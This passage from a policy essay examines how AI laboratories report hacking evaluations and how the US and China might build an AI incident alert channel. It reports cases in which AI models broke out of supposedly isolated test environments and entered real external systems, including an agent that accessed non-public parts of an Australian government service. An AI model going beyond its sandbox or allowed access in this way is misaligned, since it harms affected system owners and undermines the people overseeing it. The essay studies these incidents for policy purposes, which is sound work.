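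Bucknall and colleagues also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries wanted to avoid an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Methods for keeping an AI model inside its test environment might be a modern equivalent, if laboratories could explain them without showing how to build a stronger model.

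These are expert judgements about risk, and the paper doesn't measure the benefits. They suggest that a laboratory could agree with foreign researchers on a report format, and perhaps on a way to prove that it ran the tests it describes, while keeping the hacking tasks private.

### Signals that cost something

A laboratory can back up its report with a costly signal. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes four kinds by when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct affects that cost. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) and Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) apply them to AI. The examples in the table adapt these ideas to a report on hacking.

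| Signal | When the sender pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Promise to report every flaw within 90 days, and let an auditor publish any failure | People at home may forgive a broken promise to a rival |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Build an expensive centre for testing safeguards | A hostile state may pay too, to gain time |
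| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Pay every year for outside checks on how it uses its chips | A hostile state may pay for these as well |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can earn some of the cost back | Deposit money and recover it as makers receive the reports | The deposit may be small compared with the value of an attack |

In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of costly signal made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. That is encouraging for a laboratory with a limited budget. But one of Quek's main examples is a state that builds bomb shelters to show that it will fight, and a signal that makes a threat believable may not work as well for reassurance.

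Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. This is harder than deciding how to present a hacking report, but two of the difficulties they describe also apply to smaller promises.

A shift in power can make a promise less credible. Suppose a state would gain 20 units of benefit by breaking a promise but lose 25 in reputation (the numbers are invented). It keeps its word. If AI later raises the gain to 60, the state would benefit from breaking the promise, and a rival who foresees this will trust the promise less today.

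Intentions can also change. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the current government is hostile, and a 25% chance that a peaceful government would turn hostile once it had more power. If hostile governments stay hostile, the rival should expect a 47.5% chance of facing a hostile government later. Even a signal that proved the current government peaceful would lower that chance only to 25%. The signal would still be worth sending, but the rival would have good reason to keep preparing.

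Patell and Guest expect that no single measure would be enough in the extreme case, so they suggest combining several. They note that reassurance gets easier when the adversary isn't sure that overwhelming power is possible or that the United States would abuse it. One suggestion is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its models to behave. A laboratory could also publish a rule that its model must refuse to help attack civilian infrastructure in any country. But foreign readers would know that such a rule means little for a version of the model without safeguards.

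A laboratory can't make commitments on its government's behalf. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. CSET argues that commitments are more credible when companies and governments send compatible messages. If a company offers to help Chinese manufacturers while an American official describes its model as a weapon against China, Chinese analysts will probably give more weight to the official.

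### Would secrecy be safer?

Any report can cause alarm, but if a laboratory publishes nothing, a rival government may still discover a lead that is hidden from the public. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that states have strong incentives to monitor each other's AI progress and that China and the United States have both done so for years. Spies may learn of a high test score without learning the test's limits or what the laboratory did to help defenders.

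Too much openness can endanger a state. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring must reveal enough to assure a rival that a state is keeping an agreement, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If no arrangement does both, the two sides keep arming. They found evidence of this trade-off in the struggle over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in great-power rivalry between the world wars and in the Cold War.

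Hacking research is an extreme case because the list of flaws a laboratory reported is the best evidence that it was looking for flaws to repair, but it is also what an attacker wants until users install the repairs. A laboratory can avoid much of this conflict by publishing hashes of the details immediately and the details themselves once users have installed the repairs, when they are much less useful to an attacker.

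Waiting helps with only some of what a rival wants to know. An analysis in War on the Rocks of how to verify AI agreements covers what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else the inspectors would learn and whether they would detect a breach in time. Evidence of whether an intelligence service uses a model to attack may stay secret for decades, and no disclosure by a laboratory can settle that question.

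### Does reassurance weaken deterrence or accountability?

Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is meant to benefit the country that offers it, by making a preventive attack less likely. This is their reply to the objection that a country shouldn't comfort its adversaries, who may behave better if they are afraid. They note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war. The strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat deters only if its target expects to be left alone when it complies. A country can therefore keep its ability to retaliate while showing that it isn't preparing to strike first.

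The objection is harder to answer when reassurance means giving something up. American spies might want to exploit a flaw in a product that only Chinese organisations use. A laboratory that reports the flaw takes away that option and gains little except some trust. If American hospitals also use the product, reporting the flaw protects them, so the case for reporting it is much stronger.

Moving the most alarming results into confidential reports would also weaken accountability at home. Journalists and independent researchers couldn't check the results, and a company could cite foreign sensitivities to hide an embarrassing failure. To prevent this, an institute that has seen the full report could state publicly whether the company's summary is fair. The company could also publish a hash of the report and a date for releasing it.

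Incidents in which a model escapes control are good candidates for prompt publication. The public has a strong interest in them, and Chinese institutions have been more willing to treat them as a shared danger than as an American threat. The laboratory would still need to withhold details of any flaw the model used until the affected product's maker had fixed it.

### One finding, two announcements

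Imagine that an American laboratory called Fernhill has built a model, Osprey, that can break into industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in power stations and waterworks. In tests, Osprey took control of undefended equipment in 9 of 20 trials with its safeguards off, and refused every time with them on. Fernhill also found 40 flaws in controllers from eight manufacturers, two of them Chinese.

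A boastful announcement might read:

> Osprey is the most powerful cyber model ever built. In 45% of test attempts, it seized control of the kind of equipment that runs power grids around the world. This breakthrough extends America's lead at a critical moment. Osprey is too dangerous to release, so we are giving it to trusted American and allied partners. We are working closely with the US government to keep the free world ahead of its adversaries.

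A plainer one might read:

> Osprey took control of undefended industrial equipment in 9 of 20 trials with its safeguards off, and refused in all 20 with them on. We have not tested it against a defended plant. We found 40 flaws in products from eight manufacturers. We told all eight on the same day, whatever their country, and suggested repairs. We have published a hash of each finding and will publish the details once repairs are widely installed. Twelve of our staff and one government testing institute can use the version without safeguards. We have not given it to any military or intelligence service. An outside auditor will report every quarter on whether this has changed. We have deposited $50 million with a foundation that repairs open-source software, and we get it back only if the auditor confirms that we reported every flaw on time.

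Both announcements describe the test truthfully. They differ mostly in what Fernhill did before writing them. It can publish the plain one only if it has already told the Chinese manufacturers, hired the auditor, restricted access and paid the deposit.

| What a wary Chinese analyst asks | After the boastful announcement | After the plain announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | It may take over a working power grid nearly half the time | It is dangerous to undefended equipment; nobody knows how it would do against a defended plant |
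| What is it for? | American advantage, in the company's own words | Probably repair, although Washington could demand the model |
| Is China exposed? | Probably, and nobody has offered to help | Yes, but two Chinese manufacturers now have the details |
| What should China do? | Search its own grid urgently and build an equivalent | Check the suggested repairs, watch for the audits and perhaps still build an equivalent |

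The plain announcement gives the analyst less reason to believe that Fernhill is preparing an attack, but it may do little to stop China from trying to catch up. An analyst could still conclude, as 360 did about Mythos, that China needs its own version of Osprey, and the announcement describes more accurately how well the model works.

A very suspicious analyst would find other gaps. Fernhill might have reported 40 flaws and kept ten secret. The suggested repairs might contain back doors, so the Chinese manufacturers would have to inspect them. The auditor may be American and subject to US secrecy orders. The deposit would be a trivial sum to an intelligence service that wanted access to China's power grid. If Washington announced new chip controls in the same week, the analyst might well decide that the company's promises didn't matter.

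Fernhill would also face critics at home. A member of Congress could ask why it told Chinese manufacturers, and so probably the Chinese government, about flaws in equipment that American waterworks were still using. Fernhill could answer that the manufacturers are best placed to repair the controllers. That is a good answer if the repairs arrive quickly, but if they take six months, American waterworks could remain exposed to anyone in China who has seen the reports.

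## What can governments do when a test or a report is taken for a threat?

In 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have kept them isolated. OpenAI disclosed one such break-in, at Hugging Face, in July. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly by discounting signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

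In June an OpenAI agent also entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says this was part of an internal training and evaluation exercise, and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government didn't learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

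Australia is an American ally, so its government could treat the breach as a company's negligence. If the same agent had entered a Chinese health ministry's network, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to computers used by an American AI company and found no ransom demand or explanation. Espionage often looks like this. The ministry would also know that Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and might doubt that an American company would enter a foreign ministry's network without its government's knowledge. Three months of silence would look like concealment. If the company then blamed a badly configured test, it would be giving an excuse that an intelligence service might also use.

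The danger would be greatest in a crisis. A state that expects an attack on its power grid has little time to find out whether the intruder in the grid's office computers is a spy, a saboteur or an AI model searching for the answer to a test.

### What rivals have used before

During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. They used teleprinters because written text gave translators time and left less room for error. Operators tested the line every hour. On June 8, 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship. Without the message, Soviet officers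 might have thought the aircraft were joining the war.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, and to give the date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. The United States and China had no comparable agreement when China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, but the Pentagon said China had given it some advance notice.

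A government can receive a notice and still fail to pass it on to the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that Russia came close to retaliating. In the Medicare case, by contrast, the country responsible was late in sending the warning.

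The agreement closest to the AI problem is the understanding Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached in September 2015. Each promised that his government would not use hacking to steal trade secrets for its own companies. They also promised timely answers to requests for help with malicious hacking, regular ministerial talks and a hotline. The security firm FireEye found far fewer Chinese intrusions by the following spring, but the decline had begun in 2014, when Xi was reorganising the armed forces and the United States had just indicted five Chinese officers. In late 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the understanding allowed.

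Launch notices have lasted better than the 2015 promise, partly because radar can check them. The promise allowed ordinary spying but forbade theft for commercial gain, so proving a breach meant proving what the stolen files were for. An AI incident falls between these cases because the victim can often confirm that the intrusion happened as described but can't observe why it happened.

### Measures designed for AI

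A confidence-building measure is an agreed exchange of information, notice or contact meant to keep states from misreading each other. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the idea to military AI. One of their models was the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, under which American and Soviet captains followed common rules when their ships met, and naval officers from both sides reviewed incidents every year. Horowitz and Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles and aircraft, whose behaviour may be hard for another country's crews to interpret. They also proposed that states keep strict human control over nuclear launches, explain how they test military AI and share civilian research on AI safety.

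Their proposals mostly concern machines that officers can see at a distance. A language model breaking into a network is invisible until someone notices, and a private company may be running it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, comes closer to that problem. It grew out of a workshop that OpenAI organised with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and covers six measures:

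- crisis hotlines;
- sharing of information about incidents;
- system cards and similar reports;
- labels that show where AI-made content came from;
- joint red-teaming and tabletop exercises;
- shared datasets and evaluations.

Shoker and colleagues included system cards among the ways to reassure a rival, although the cards can also cause alarm. A card builds more confidence if foreign readers can ask its authors what a score means. Joint red-teaming would answer more questions, but it could also teach each side how to get stronger hacking performance from a model, a risk Bucknall and colleagues raised about joint evaluations.

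### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. The two sides held no second round before President Biden left office, but Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

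Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. The American side proposed that AI laboratories regulate themselves and share information. This would require little of either government, which suited an administration that disliked regulation. Laboratories are also the first to know when a test goes wrong. But an exchange among companies would leave out the intelligence services, whose plans worry a rival most.

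On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes it as covering incidents that threaten national security. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Leaving them out made agreement easier, but Chinese officials had treated those controls as evidence of American intentions.

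The leaders accepted the channel during Xi's visit to Washington later that week. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The Chinese statement gave few details. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

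The two governments describe what they agreed in September and November differently.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Subjects | Risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing before release and human judgement | Risks and benefits |
| Result of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails", and a human involved in any major military action | Closer coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control |

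The odd name comes from Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. Apart from the name, the two governments' September statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), nearly match. Their accounts differed more in November. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed not to let AI launch major military operations on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military decisions in its passage on AI, and it attributes the call for human control to Xi rather than presenting it as a joint commitment.

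### Did the dialogue meet?

The September statements called the November meeting the "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying the first dialogue took place within the trade consultations. The trade officials had a working relationship and could move quickly, but they don't run armies or defend networks.

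Preparations for November are hard to trace. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026), "When will the China-US AI dialogue hold its first meeting?"). Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on November 10 that there had been technical-level conversations but nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). The same day, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release.

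Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that "minimum guardrails" would be good but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither government's account mentions a session of the China-US AI dialogue. On November 24, legal scholar Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?") still described a session as due that month.

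There is no public evidence that the dialogue took place in November as planned, or that it led to any decisions. Officials may have met quietly, and Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel is also unfinished. Berkowitz (2026) noted in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. EconoTimes reported the same gaps on November 17 and added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

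### What an alert could explain

An early alert can reassure the victim more than an explanation given after it has found the intruder. Imagine 100 intrusions (the numbers are invented) in which a model from one country has entered a network in another. Sixty are accidents and 40 are deliberate, so the victim initially puts the chance that it is under attack at 40%. The responsible government sends an alert before the victim notices anything in 42 of the accidents but in only four of the deliberate cases, because an attacker who announces an intrusion usually loses access to the network. If the victim receives an early alert, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate falls to about 9% (4 of 46).

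- If an alert arrives first, 42 accidents and four attacks fit the evidence. The belief in an attack falls to about 9%.
- If the victim finds the intruder first, 18 accidents and 36 attacks remain. The belief rises to about 67%, and a claim that it was an accident changes nothing, because every government would make it.

Once a channel exists, a government that says nothing about an incident looks guilty, which is unfair if its laboratory hasn't noticed its own model's break-in or hasn't reported it. Washington could have sent an alert about the Medicare breach only if OpenAI had told it, so the channel needs domestic rules that make laboratories report quickly.

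An attacker could also send an alert as cover. If half of the 40 attackers did so, an early alert would lower the victim's estimate of the chance of an attack only to about 32%. The alert would still be useful if it contained details the victim could check, such as the times of the intrusion and the machines involved, because these would help the victim remove the intruder whatever the sender intended.

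Even a complete and accurate alert can't prove that a test had a benign purpose. It can establish that a model entered a network during a test, but the victim will still want to know why the laboratory was teaching the model to break into networks and who else would use the model. A government could answer truthfully and have no way to prove its answers, as biodefence officials found with their yearly declarations.

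The channel is also of little use when a published report causes the alarm. Before the September summit, Chinese officials worried about what Mythos could do and who had access to it, and an incident alert answers neither question. The dialogue would be a better place to ask what a test measured or whether an American agency has the version without safeguards. Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices could help with the first question.

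### Deciding what counts as an incident

According to EconoTimes, LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no shared criteria for sending a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. One could therefore still mistake a technical event for an attack. A missile launch is easy to define, but models often misbehave in tests, and an alert about every case would make the serious ones easy to miss.

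Chinese commentators close to the negotiations want much the same thing as LaRoche. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?"), from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, proposed that the governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Citing people involved in the Chinese negotiations, the account said that time was short in September and that both countries planned to take up specific questions in November.

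Public health has a working model, and Yang (2026) prefers that comparison to the military one in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. Under the International Health Regulations, a government asks four questions about an outbreak: whether its effects are serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization.

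An AI version could replace the question about travel and trade with one about whether another government might mistake the event for an attack. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it was unusual and crossed a border, so it would have qualified. Governments have sometimes reported outbreaks late to protect their trade or reputation, and they would have similar reasons to delay an AI alert. A fixed deadline at least makes delays easier to recognise.

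### The case against relying on it

Sceptics can point to how China has used its existing lines of communication with Washington. After Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled several sets of military talks, and some did not resume until after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese strategists have long argued that crisis lines can encourage the United States to take risks near China's coast. They could similarly argue that an American laboratory might test AI less carefully if it expected its mistakes to be excused after a phone call.

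The American commitment is doubtful too. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulations that would control or suppress the technology. A day later, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" while praising the new agreement. In EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said, much as Lim and Kok's experts did, that cooperation is possible but distrust could get in the way. He suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

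Hotlines are for governments that distrust each other. Moscow and Washington kept theirs through decades of hostility. Kosygin had no particular reason to trust Johnson, but the *Liberty* message was still useful because it referred to aircraft that Soviet forces could watch. China might accept a warning about an escaped model even on a channel it refuses to answer in a dispute over Taiwan, because it would want to protect its own networks. The channel would also cost very little.

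That reply is persuasive for accidents that both governments want to contain, but much weaker for a crisis in which one wants the other to stay uncertain. Regular use would improve the odds, which is why *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a "habit of talking". Officials could exchange test messages, as the hotline's operators did, and rehearse an invented incident to check that an alert reaches the people defending the network, the stage at which the Norwegian rocket notice failed.

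Abiri points out that an alert helps only after something has gone wrong, and wants the dialogue to cover next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Anthropic and Medicare incidents suggest starting earlier, with testing. Either government could, without the other's agreement, require its laboratories to confirm before each hacking test that it has no route to the internet, and to report any escape within a day.
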